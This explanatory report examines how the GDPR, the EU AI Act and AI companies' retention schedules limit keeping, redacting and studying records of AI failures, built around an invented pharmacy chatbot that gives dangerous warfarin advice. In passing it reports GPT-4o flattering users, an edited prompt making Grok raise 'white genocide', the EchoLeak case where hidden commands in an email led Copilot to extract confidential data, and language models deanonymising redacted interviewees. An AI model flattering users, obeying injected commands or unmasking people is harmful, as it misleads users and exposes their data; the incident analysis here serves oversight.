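# How privacy law constrains learning from deployment failures of AI systems

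## What does learning from an AI failure require, and what does privacy law cover?

Companies test AI systems before release, but some failures appear only in use, when people type things that no tester thought of. A deployment failure is harmful or unintended behaviour of an AI system in real use, and the term includes misuse that the system's safeguards missed. The best evidence of what went wrong is usually the incident record, which consists of the stored prompts and outputs and the technical data around them. People tell chatbots about their health, families and jobs, so this record is often personal data. Privacy law then limits how long a company may keep it, how the company may use it and who else may see it. The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, while the United States has no single equivalent.

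### An invented failure and its record

Suppose an online pharmacy in Belgium runs a support chatbot that can look up orders and product leaflets, built on a language model rented from an AI company. A customer writes in about a late parcel containing her mother's warfarin, a blood thinner. Over forty messages, the conversation moves from the delivery to her mother's health. The customer says that her mother has weak kidneys and missed yesterday's tablet, and asks whether her mother should take two today. The chatbot says yes, although standard advice on warfarin is not to double up after a missed dose. A few days later, the mother is in hospital with internal bleeding.

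The final reply is compatible with several explanations, each of which calls for a different repair. The software around the model may have cut the earliest messages to save space, so the drug's name no longer reached the model. The pharmacy's standing instructions may have discouraged the agent from sending people to a pharmacist. The leaflet lookup may have returned the page for another medicine. Or the model may have received the right information and still answered wrongly, perhaps after an update that made it more inclined to agree with users.

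Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out a framework for telling such explanations apart. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the unsafe act to the supervision and the organisation behind it. For AI agents they sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between user, model and tools.
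- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion: how the user put the task, which tools worked, and what information came in. That information may contain a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in the behaviour itself, in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. The label implies nothing about a human-like mind.

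Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, and factors in the other two groups can lead to them. If the agent's reply ignored the warfarin, the agent made an error of observation, but a few lines of scaffolding code might have caused it. The cause can be far removed from the conversation, and reading chats would have done little to explain two failures in 2025. When an update in April made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. A month later, xAI attributed its Grok chatbot's unprompted talk of "white genocide" in South Africa to an edit of the system prompt.

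Ezell and colleagues mark which causes each kind of evidence can help identify. The table shows their mapping alongside the warfarin case.

| Part of the record | In the warfarin case | Causes it bears on, according to Ezell and colleagues | Personal data in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | The daughter's messages | Contextual | Almost always |
| External information | The leaflet that the agent retrieved | Contextual | Sometimes |
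| System prompt | The pharmacy's standing instructions | System | Rarely |
| Scaffolding logs | Which messages the software cut; safety-filter scores | System | Often, since they copy the text |
| Reasoning traces | Text that the model generated before replying | All three | Often |
| Responses and actions | The dosing advice; the order lookup | All three | Often |
| Metadata | Times, session and user identifiers, location | All three | Usually |
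| System documents and change logs | Notes on the latest model update | System | Rarely |
| Model version, settings and access | The exact model, its temperature and random seed | All three, but chiefly for reconstruction | Rarely |
| Tool data | The leaflet tool's version and errors; the order history | Contextual | Depends on the tool |

The mapping is rough in places. It ties user prompts only to contextual factors, but investigators cannot tell that a system misunderstood a question without reading the question. Reasoning traces are relevant to everything, but they do not always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) would add the organisation's own records, including approvals, documented safeguards and lines of escalation. It also cites an analysis of generative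 AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that depends on such reports may learn of a failure well after the conversation has ended, so it has to keep the log until then.

A real case resembles the invented one. In August 2025, Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* described a 60-year-old who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide. After three months he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia, and later had hallucinations. He said ChatGPT had told him bromide could replace chloride. His doctors never obtained the conversation log and could narrow the model down only to version 3.5 or 4.0. The log matters because "individual responses are unique and build from previous inputs", as The Jerusalem Post quotes the doctors. They noted that the swap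 probably makes sense for cleaning. Without the log, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT gave the man reckless dietary advice or a fair answer to a question that never mentioned food. Neither outlet reports that a privacy rule kept the log from the doctors.

### Four uses of the record

**Analysis** means finding the cause, and it draws on the widest range of material: the whole conversation, the reasoning traces, the tool data and the change logs. Analysts can usually work without the customer's name, but they need the details about the warfarin and the kidneys because those facts make the reply dangerous.

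**Replay** means rerunning the inputs of a past failure, on the same model or a newer one, to see whether the failure recurs. Its requirements are narrower but much stricter. Ezell and colleagues call for the complete inputs to the model, the same model version and the same runtime environment. For the pharmacy, the inputs are all forty messages in order, the system prompt and the leaflet as retrieved. The doctors in the bromism case tried a rough substitute by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its suggestions included bromide, with a remark that context mattered but no specific health warning. The test made the patient's account more plausible but didn't establish what he had read.

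**Training** means using the failure to change the model. A developer needs the input, the bad output and some judgement of what a good answer would have been, preferably for many similar cases. Timestamps and session identifiers add little. But training puts the conversation to a new use, and models sometimes memorise training text and later reproduce it.

**Outside checking** lets a regulator, an academic or the injured person's expert test the company's account. The checker needs whatever evidence the company's analysis used and some assurance that nobody has altered it, which is why Sidhu and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs with audit trails. At present, outsiders seldom get this evidence. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they lack activity logs. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract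 confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway.

They propose keeping two versions of sensitive logs. The incident report would include a redacted version, with identifying details removed or masked, and the developer would keep the complete log for investigators who ask for it. The plan works only if someone is allowed to keep the complete log.

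### What the GDPR covers

Article 4 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified indirectly, through a location, an online identifier or a combination of facts about their health or circumstances, so removing a name does not necessarily take a record outside the law. "Processing" is defined just as broadly and includes storing and erasing data, so a log containing personal data needs a legal justification even if nobody ever opens it.

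Under this definition, it does not matter who typed the information. The mother never used the pharmacy's agent and may not know it exists, but the record contains her medication, her kidney disease and her missed dose. She and her daughter are both data subjects, the GDPR's term for people whom data concern. Chats often include data about other people, such as a colleague in a pasted email or a former partner in a request for advice. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so the daughter has no duties under it, but the pharmacy does. In 2024, a taskforce of European regulators took a similar view of ChatGPT, holding OpenAI responsible for compliance even when users put personal details into prompts, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. If the mother died, the GDPR would no longer protect her data but would still protect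 her daughter's.

The definition is likely to last. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in a reform package, the Digital Omnibus. But White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to defend the existing wording. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

Duties fall mainly on the **controller**, who decides why and how to use the data. A **processor** handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the pharmacy is the controller, and the AI company is a processor while it only generates replies. A firm's role depends on the particular use of data, so one firm can hold both. If the AI company kept the chat to study weaknesses in its own model, it would probably become a controller for that use because it would be choosing its own purpose. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI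 System*, a training text on data protection, likewise treats the provider's role as depending on the processing in question. This matters for safety work because the company best placed to find the cause of a failure may hold the evidence only on another party's instructions. Being American would not exempt the AI company from the GDPR, which also covers firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it.

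Article 5 sets out the principles that every use of personal data must respect. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Beyond that:

- **Purpose limitation** bars the reuse of data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the controller collected them.
- **Data minimisation** confines the data to what the purpose makes necessary.
- **Accuracy** requires reasonable steps to correct or erase false data. The principle takes account of the purpose, so a faithful copy of a false reply presumably passes when the purpose is to study that reply.
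- **Storage limitation** forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Article 5 gives no number of days.
- **Integrity and confidentiality** call for proper security.
- **Accountability** obliges the controller to be able to demonstrate all of this.

A controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests, meaning a need that the person's interests and rights do not override. Answering the daughter's question about her parcel fits the contract basis easily. Investigating the failure afterwards fits it less well, and the pharmacy would more likely rely on a legal obligation or legitimate interests. If the controller uses the data for a new purpose without fresh consent or a specific law that allows it, it must also assess whether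 that purpose is compatible with the original one. The factors include the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the person gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which separates the data from the information needed to link them to someone.

For some data, a legal basis is not enough. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, sex life, political opinions, religion and several other matters unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests, and the daughter's consent would not obviously cover her mother's data. Another exception covers legal claims, which would help once the family sued. There are also exceptions for the safety of health care and for scientific research, but both depend on a further EU or national law with suitable safeguards.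 This makes medical failures harder to investigate, because the details that explain the harm fall under the strictest rule. Article 10 separately restricts the processing of data about offences, including records of criminal misuse.

The GDPR can support learning from AI failures as well as hinder it. Its Articles 25 and 32 require controllers to manage the risks of their processing, and *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* infers from such duties that organisations must track harms their forecasts missed. Once such a harm has occurred, its recurrence is foreseeable. Still, Sidhu and colleagues, who recommend both traceable logs and minimal data collection, concede that minimisation can remove detail needed to trace an incident.

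### The United States, and three sources of constraint

The United States has no general federal privacy law. State laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act fill part of the gap, and federal rules cover particular sectors. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not the company behind a chatbot that a patient consults directly. Company promises therefore matter more, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice.

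A record can be missing or locked because of law, contract or company policy, and "privacy" is a poor name for all three. Legal obligations apply whether or not the company agrees to them, while contractual ones apply because two parties signed the contract. The clearest contractual example is zero data retention, a term under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. Company policy is the firm's own choice, such as the 30-day retention default that Ezell and colleagues found at Anthropic in May 2025. They similarly list short retention periods among the operational obstacles to investigation and data protection rules among the legal ones.

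Law, contracts and internal settings interact. The GDPR requires a contract between controller and processor, so a processor that breaches its customer's instructions can also break the law. The GDPR also requires controllers to tell people how long they will store data, or how they will decide, so an internal setting becomes a public commitment.

The reason a record is missing determines who could change the outcome next time. Suppose the warfarin chat is gone by the time the investigator asks for it. If a statute required its erasure, only a legislature can change that requirement. If the pharmacy had bought zero data retention, the pharmacy and the AI company can renegotiate their contract. If a default timer deleted the chat, the company that set the timer can lengthen it, provided it can justify the longer period under the storage limitation rule and tells its users.

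## How long may the records of a failure be kept?

The GDPR's storage limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e), sets no fixed period, so the controller has to decide how long to keep each record and be able to justify that decision. A few other EU rules set minimum periods for AI records, but companies delete most chats on schedules they choose themselves.

### From a purpose to a deletion date

How long personal data may be kept depends on how long they are needed for their purpose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* gives two examples. A company that uses personal data only to check a login should erase them once the login has succeeded. A company preparing a legal claim can keep the relevant data for as long as the proceedings require, which may be years.

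One record often serves several purposes. The pharmacy in the invented warfarin case needs the order details until the parcel has arrived and the time for complaints has passed. It might want to keep its chat logs for some weeks to check the chatbot's answers. Once the family complains, the pharmacy needs the dosing exchange until the dispute ends. The British regulator, the ICO, applies a national version of the GDPR with the same storage rule, and it accepts that a controller may keep data while any one of its stated purposes still applies. But each purpose covers only the data needed for it, so delivering the parcel doesn't justify keeping a record of the mother's kidney disease.

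The controller must also ask whether it still needs to be able to identify the people in the record. If not, it can anonymise the record and keep the anonymised version indefinitely. Replacing the daughter's name with a code does not usually anonymise the record, because pseudonymised data are still personal data.

According to Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a German lawyer's commentary, controllers must document each retention period or the criteria for it, review their holdings regularly, and erase expired data without waiting for a request. Helbing traces the duty to erase unprompted to judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, including the 2014 Google Spain case. A deletion timer is a convenient way to meet these duties for millions of records. Moving old logs offline is no substitute for erasing them, because the ICO treats offline storage as continued processing.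 The ICO also expects deletion to extend to backups.

A controller may take into account how late problems come to light. In the ICO's example, a bank may need to keep several weeks of security footage from a cash machine, because a victim of fraud may notice nothing until the bank statement arrives. A pub needs its security footage only briefly, because people notice a fight at once, but if someone reports a crime, the pub must keep the footage until the police have had time to collect it. The same guidance rules out keeping data indefinitely "just in case", or where there is only a small possibility of using them.

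### Requests to erase a record, or to freeze it

The daughter might want the chat erased. Article 17 of the GDPR lets her demand this if the pharmacy no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. She can also demand it if she withdraws the consent on which the pharmacy relied, or if she objects to the processing and the pharmacy has no overriding reason to continue. Her mother has the same right over her own data. The pharmacy normally has one month to respond.

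Article 17 also has exceptions, and two matter most after a failure. A controller may refuse erasure if EU or national law requires it to process the data, though an American statute, a contract or an internal policy does not qualify. A controller may also refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. If the pharmacy expects a lawsuit over the mother's hospital stay, it can keep the dosing advice even if the daughter wants it erased. It cannot use the lawsuit to justify keeping her unrelated chats, and the ICO expects deletion once a claim can no longer arise.

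The exceptions to the right to erasure don't include safety investigations as such. A company that wants to keep studying a failure after an erasure request has to show overriding grounds or qualify for a listed exception, such as the one for scientific research, which has its own conditions. An investigation that depends on the user's consent is especially easy to disrupt, because the user can withdraw that consent partway through.

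Article 18 provides for restriction of processing, under which the controller keeps storing the data but stops using them, except with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. A person can demand restriction while a dispute over the data's accuracy or an objection is pending, or as an alternative to erasing unlawfully processed data. The last ground, and the most useful after an AI failure, applies when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim. The daughter could use it to stop the pharmacy deleting the chat on schedule, but she would have to know that the log existed and ask before it was deleted.

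The right to restrict processing belongs to the individual, so the pharmacy cannot invoke it against the daughter's request for erasure. The pharmacy can still achieve a similar result by exempting a suspicious chat from automatic deletion and letting only investigators open it. Like any other storage, this needs a purpose, a legal basis and an end date. A formal Article 18 restriction also limits what engineers can do with the record. They probably could not replay the chat in a test without the daughter's consent, unless the pharmacy could argue that the test protected the rights of other patients.

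### Duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets minimum periods for keeping some records. High-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties, must log events automatically. They include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and certain AI components of regulated products. Both providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, who use it in their work, must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26, as amended, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

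Two qualifications weaken the six-month minimum. It covers only logs under the company's control, and it applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The effect of the second qualification is unclear, but since the GDPR contains no shorter period, it probably limits what goes into the log more than how long the log is kept. The AI Act also does not expressly require logs to contain every prompt and reply. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system, so a log might comply without containing the words that caused the harm.

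Article 18 of the AI Act sets a much longer period, ten years from the system's release, but for different material. Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management records, and the certificates and declarations showing that the system met the rules. These documents could help an investigator establish how the developers designed and tested the system, but they would not reveal what the daughter asked.

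The log and document duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties would probably not cover the pharmacy's chatbot in any case, because looking up orders and leaflets is not a listed high-risk use.

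Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Under its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. The documentation includes a root cause analysis that describes the harmful outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It also covers related patterns, such as those in data on near misses. Signatories keep descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release.

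The five-year rule gives a developer a good reason to preserve evidence it has already found, but it does less to protect evidence nobody has noticed. Signatories report what they know, with redactions where other EU law requires them, and note which information they do not yet have. If a chat were automatically deleted before anyone linked it to an injury, the developer would keep an incomplete report for five years.

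### The schedules at Anthropic and OpenAI

For now, companies' own schedules determine how long most records are kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the terms for Claude's consumer plans, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives those for businesses. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers ChatGPT, and its developer documentation covers its API, the interface through which another company's software, such as the pharmacy's chatbot, sends text to the model. The table gives the default terms in late 2026.

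| | Claude, consumer plans | Claude API | ChatGPT | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store more |
| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 more days | Same 30-day limit | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions | Depends on the feature |
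| Chats flagged as misuse | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Longer where security or law requires; no fixed period | Longer where law or protection from harm requires; no fixed period |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years if flagged | Up to 7 years if flagged | No period stated | Up to 30 days by default, in the same logs |
| Chats allowed for model improvement | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period stated | De-identified copies can outlast deletion; no fixed period | Used only if the customer opts in; no separate period stated |

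The 30 days start at different times in different products. On the Claude API, they start when the text arrives or the model generates it. In ChatGPT, they start when the user deletes the chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can last for years. Under ChatGPT's present terms, the man who poisoned himself with bromide would still have his conversation three months later, provided he had saved it and not deleted it. The daughter's chat went through an API, where the AI company's copy would normally be deleted within a month. The pharmacy could keep its own copy for longer. Some storage features can also keep data for longer. For example, OpenAI's Conversations service holds data until the customer deletes it.

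When a user permits training on their chats, another copy of the data is kept for a different length of time. If a Claude user deletes a chat, Anthropic stops using it for future training, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. The policy text in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* likewise exempts content from deletion if the user allowed training and OpenAI has already de-identified the content and separated it from their account. "De-identified" is the companies' own term, and it does not settle whether the GDPR still applies to the data.

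### How much a timer destroys

The effect of a timer depends on how long failures go unnoticed. Consider a hypothetical company whose failures take 45 days on average to come to light. Assume that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that an undiscovered failure has the same chance of discovery on any given day. The probability that someone discovers a failure within *t* days is then

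1 − e^(−*t*/45).

With a 30-day deletion timer, the record still exists in 1 − e^(−0.67), or about 49%, of cases, compared with about 98% for a 180-day timer.

Some failures build up over several conversations. Suppose the daughter had consulted the chatbot about her mother's tablets for 20 days, and a 30-day timer deleted each message separately. By the last day, the first message would already be 20 days old, so someone would have to discover the failure within the next ten days to recover the whole record. If the delay before discovery runs from the last message, the chance of that is about 20%.

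| Timer | Record survives, failure within one day | Whole record survives, failure over 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49% | 20% |
| 90 days | 86% | 79% |
| 180 days | 98% | 97% |

In a further 29% of the 20-day cases, the 30-day timer leaves only the end of the record. The drug's name and the mother's illness may well have come up at the beginning. In that case, an investigator would see an answer about doubling a tablet without the facts that made it dangerous.

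The 45-day average is invented, and real delays may not fit the curve assumed here. A wrong delivery date comes to light within days, but harm from medical advice can take months to appear and longer to trace back to a chatbot. More time passes between the hospital's first suspicion and the arrival of a request at whoever holds the log. A company with figures on its own delays could use the same calculation to justify a retention period. It would also find that extending the period brings diminishing returns. In this example, a 360-day timer would save less than two percentage points more of the records than a 180-day one.

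### Does the GDPR force short timers?

TechGDPR's *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act*, a consultancy's guide, calls storage limitation a "hard ceiling" and says the GDPR emphasizes rapid deletion. This strict view is somewhat persuasive for training data, the guide's main subject, because the stated purpose may end when training does. But the guide also acknowledges that the GDPR sets no general retention periods and that the limit depends on the controller's justified purpose. Retention can therefore be long if the purpose takes a long time to fulfil. The guide also assumes that system logs should contain no personal data. The AI Act's drafters evidently expected that some would, since they made the six-month rule subject to data protection law.

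The companies' schedules count against the claim too. Anthropic serves European customers under a single GDPR, yet it uses periods of 30 days, two years, five years and seven years. For certain business customers, Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a default of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' own machines. The periods have also changed while Article 5 stayed the same. In 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* listed 90 days where the current API schedule lists 30, and ten years for user feedback where the current schedule lists five. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) introduced the five-year period for training and cited model development and safety improvements as reasons. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that in June 2026 the company imposed a 30-day minimum on most business customers who wanted to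 use its strongest models without any retention.

This history shows that companies have some discretion over how long they keep records, but a regulator could still decide that two years is too long for a flagged chat that turned out to be harmless.

The GDPR does push indirectly towards short retention periods. A company that keeps data too long risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. It also has more data to lose in a breach and more to search when someone asks for a copy of theirs. Deleting a useful log too early seldom brings a comparable penalty, at least until the AI Act's log duties begin. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend 30 days even where 120 would be defensible. The storage limitation principle requires a company to set an end date and justify it, and a longer period will be hard to justify if the company has never measured how long its failures take to surface.

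### One suspicious chat, or everybody's chats

Preserving one flagged incident is fairly easy to justify. The company knows which record it needs and why, it can tie the end date to the investigation or lawsuit, and few people's data are involved. Keeping the pub's footage after a reported crime is much the same. The company needs a way to pause automatic deletion for a single record, and it needs to do so promptly when a complaint arrives. Courts can also suspend deletion on a far larger scale, as OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* describes for ChatGPT.

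Keeping all traffic is a much larger intrusion. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 chats a day, one of which is a serious failure, and the delays are the same as in the earlier example. With a 30-day timer, the company has 3 million chats on file at any time and saves the record of about 178 of the year's 365 failures. With a 180-day timer, it has 18 million chats on file and saves about 358 records. The 180 extra records are valuable, but to get them the company must hold another 15 million chats, nearly all from people for whom nothing went wrong.

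The example of the bank's camera suggests that this isn't automatically unlawful. The ICO accepts several weeks of storage because fraud surfaces late, even though the camera also films thousands of innocent customers. A company could make the same argument for its chats if it had a defined search to run, evidence of how long problems take to surface and a fixed end date, but not if it merely thought something might turn up. It would also have to explain why something less intrusive, such as a random sample, would not be enough. The pharmacy would also need one of Article 9's exceptions because its chats are full of health data, and a future lawsuit that nobody has threatened is a weak basis for keeping every customer's questions.

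Under the present schedules, the records that disappear are mostly those of failures that no system flagged. Anthropic keeps a chat for two years when an automated system flags it as violating the usage policy. The daughter asked a reasonable question and received a bad answer, so her chat contained no violation for a misuse detector to flag. An attacker who evades the detector also leaves an unflagged chat, and in that case the missed detection is part of the failure. Both chats are deleted on the ordinary schedule, while the attempts that the detector caught are kept for two years.

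Once the ordinary API logs have expired, the remaining archive consists largely of cases that the detector recognised, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many the detector missed. A better detector built the following year cannot be run on the deleted traffic. The scores kept for seven years are little help, because Anthropic's schedule ties them to flagged chats and the text of a chat cannot be recovered from its score.

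Anthropic also keeps chats for five years if users submit them with a thumbs-down or a bug report. But the user has to recognise the answer as bad, and the daughter had no reason to complain until her mother was in hospital. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says early signs of a serious incident are often lost or overwritten before the provider hears of it, so providers should track relevant information continuously. To do this, a provider must decide in advance which information is relevant, and it may well guess wrong about a failure that no tester imagined.

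## What do redaction and anonymisation remove?

Anonymising an incident record would free a company from the retention limits. Using software to redact names and numbers often doesn't achieve this, because the remaining account of the failure is enough to identify the person. The software may also delete the one detail that explains the failure.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Suppose the pharmacy replaces the daughter's name in the warfarin chat with "customer 4471" and keeps a separate list matching codes to names. The chat is pseudonymised, but it is still personal data for the pharmacy because it has the list.

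Destroying the list would not necessarily make the chat anonymous. Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the chat is anonymous only if neither the controller nor anyone else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost and time identification would take and on the available technology, including how it is developing. An unchanged record may therefore count as anonymous one year and as personal data a few years later.

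Lawyers long disagreed about whether pseudonymised data are personal data for everyone, or only for those who can get the key. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments on possible compensation. It gave pseudonymised versions of some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision.

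The Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside and sent the case back. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), gives the reasoning. Pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may fall outside the law for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

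The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions. The law firm commentary *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, from Baker Botts, notes that the GDPR defines both terms identically, so the ruling matters for companies too.

If the pharmacy sends the coded chat to a university lab and keeps the list, the lab may be able to study it without GDPR duties, provided it has no realistic way to identify the mother or daughter. The pharmacy's duties remain. It had to tell its customers that such recipients might receive their data, and coding the chats later does not excuse a failure to do so. It also needs a legal basis for the transfer, as Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) notes, although a merely theoretical risk of re-identification helps its case if it relies on legitimate interests.

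### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data by writing this relative view into it. As White describes the proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, objected. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission decide which data stop being personal after pseudonymisation.

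The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, instead moved part of the Commission's idea into a separate article. An April draft only put Recital 26's test into the body of the law and asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation works (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). By September the wording went further, and pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026).

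According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position agreed in October keeps that rule in a new Article 25a. If a recipient who cannot identify anyone passes the data to someone who can, the transfer counts as processing personal data. Processors always remain subject to the GDPR. The university lab would therefore have more legal certainty. The AI company that answers customers on the pharmacy's behalf would still have its GDPR duties even if it received the chats in coded form. None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

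### How the software finds identifiers

The simplest redaction tools look for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address or a phone number. Names have no fixed format, so newer tools use a language model to judge from the surrounding words whether "Rose" refers to a customer or a flower. Both kinds of tool can then delete the identifiers they find or replace them with placeholders.

OpenAI has released such a tool, Privacy Filter, with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. It is small enough to run on a company's own computers, so the company can redact its chats before sending them anywhere else. To build it, OpenAI took a pretrained language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that labels each token (a word or piece of a word). The model uses the context on both sides of a token and labels up to 128,000 tokens in a single pass. A further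 step chooses the most plausible consistent sequence of labels, which helps prevent the tool from masking a first name but leaving half the surname.

The labels cover eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. No category covers age, occupation, illness or family relationship. In the warfarin chat, Privacy Filter should mask the daughter's name and address but leave the drug, the weak kidneys and the words "my mother". An analyst would find those details useful, but because of them the redacted chat still describes a particular patient.

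In OpenAI's tests on a standard benchmark, its Privacy Filter found 98.04% of the identifiers (recall), and 94.04% of the items it masked were identifiers (precision). After OpenAI corrected labelling errors in the benchmark, recall was 98.08% and precision was 96.79%. Results on unfamiliar material can be much worse. In one specialised domain, a combined score of precision and recall was 54% until OpenAI trained the model on a little data from that domain, which raised the score to 96%. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

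A recall of 98% sounds high, but a chat can contain many identifiers. If a chat has 20 of them and the tool misses each one independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33.

About one in three chats with 20 identifiers would still contain at least one after redaction. The figure is about 10% for a chat with five identifiers and 87% for a long history with 100. To reduce the risk to 1% for a chat with 20 identifiers, the tool would need to catch about 99.95% of identifiers.

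Real misses are probably not independent. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. If the 20 identifiers were four, each repeated five times, and the tool caught or missed all five mentions together, only about 8% of chats would leak, but those chats would leak the same name five times. The count also weights all misses equally, although a surviving surname does more harm than a surviving delivery date.

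### Identifying people without their names

Even redaction that caught every identifier would leave the rest of the text, and language models have made it much easier to work out who wrote it. Much of the evidence comes from 1,250 interviews about AI use that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some identifying details. Anthropic's AI had interviewed professionals, including 125 scientists, whom it asked to describe a recent research project.

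Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. The model found the correct publication for six of the interviews. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

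Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried the same dataset and judged that their system had identified 9 of 33 scientists correctly and given two wrong answers. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so both teams had to check matches by hand. Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities could be confirmed because they had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and asked an AI agent to find the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. But people who link their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

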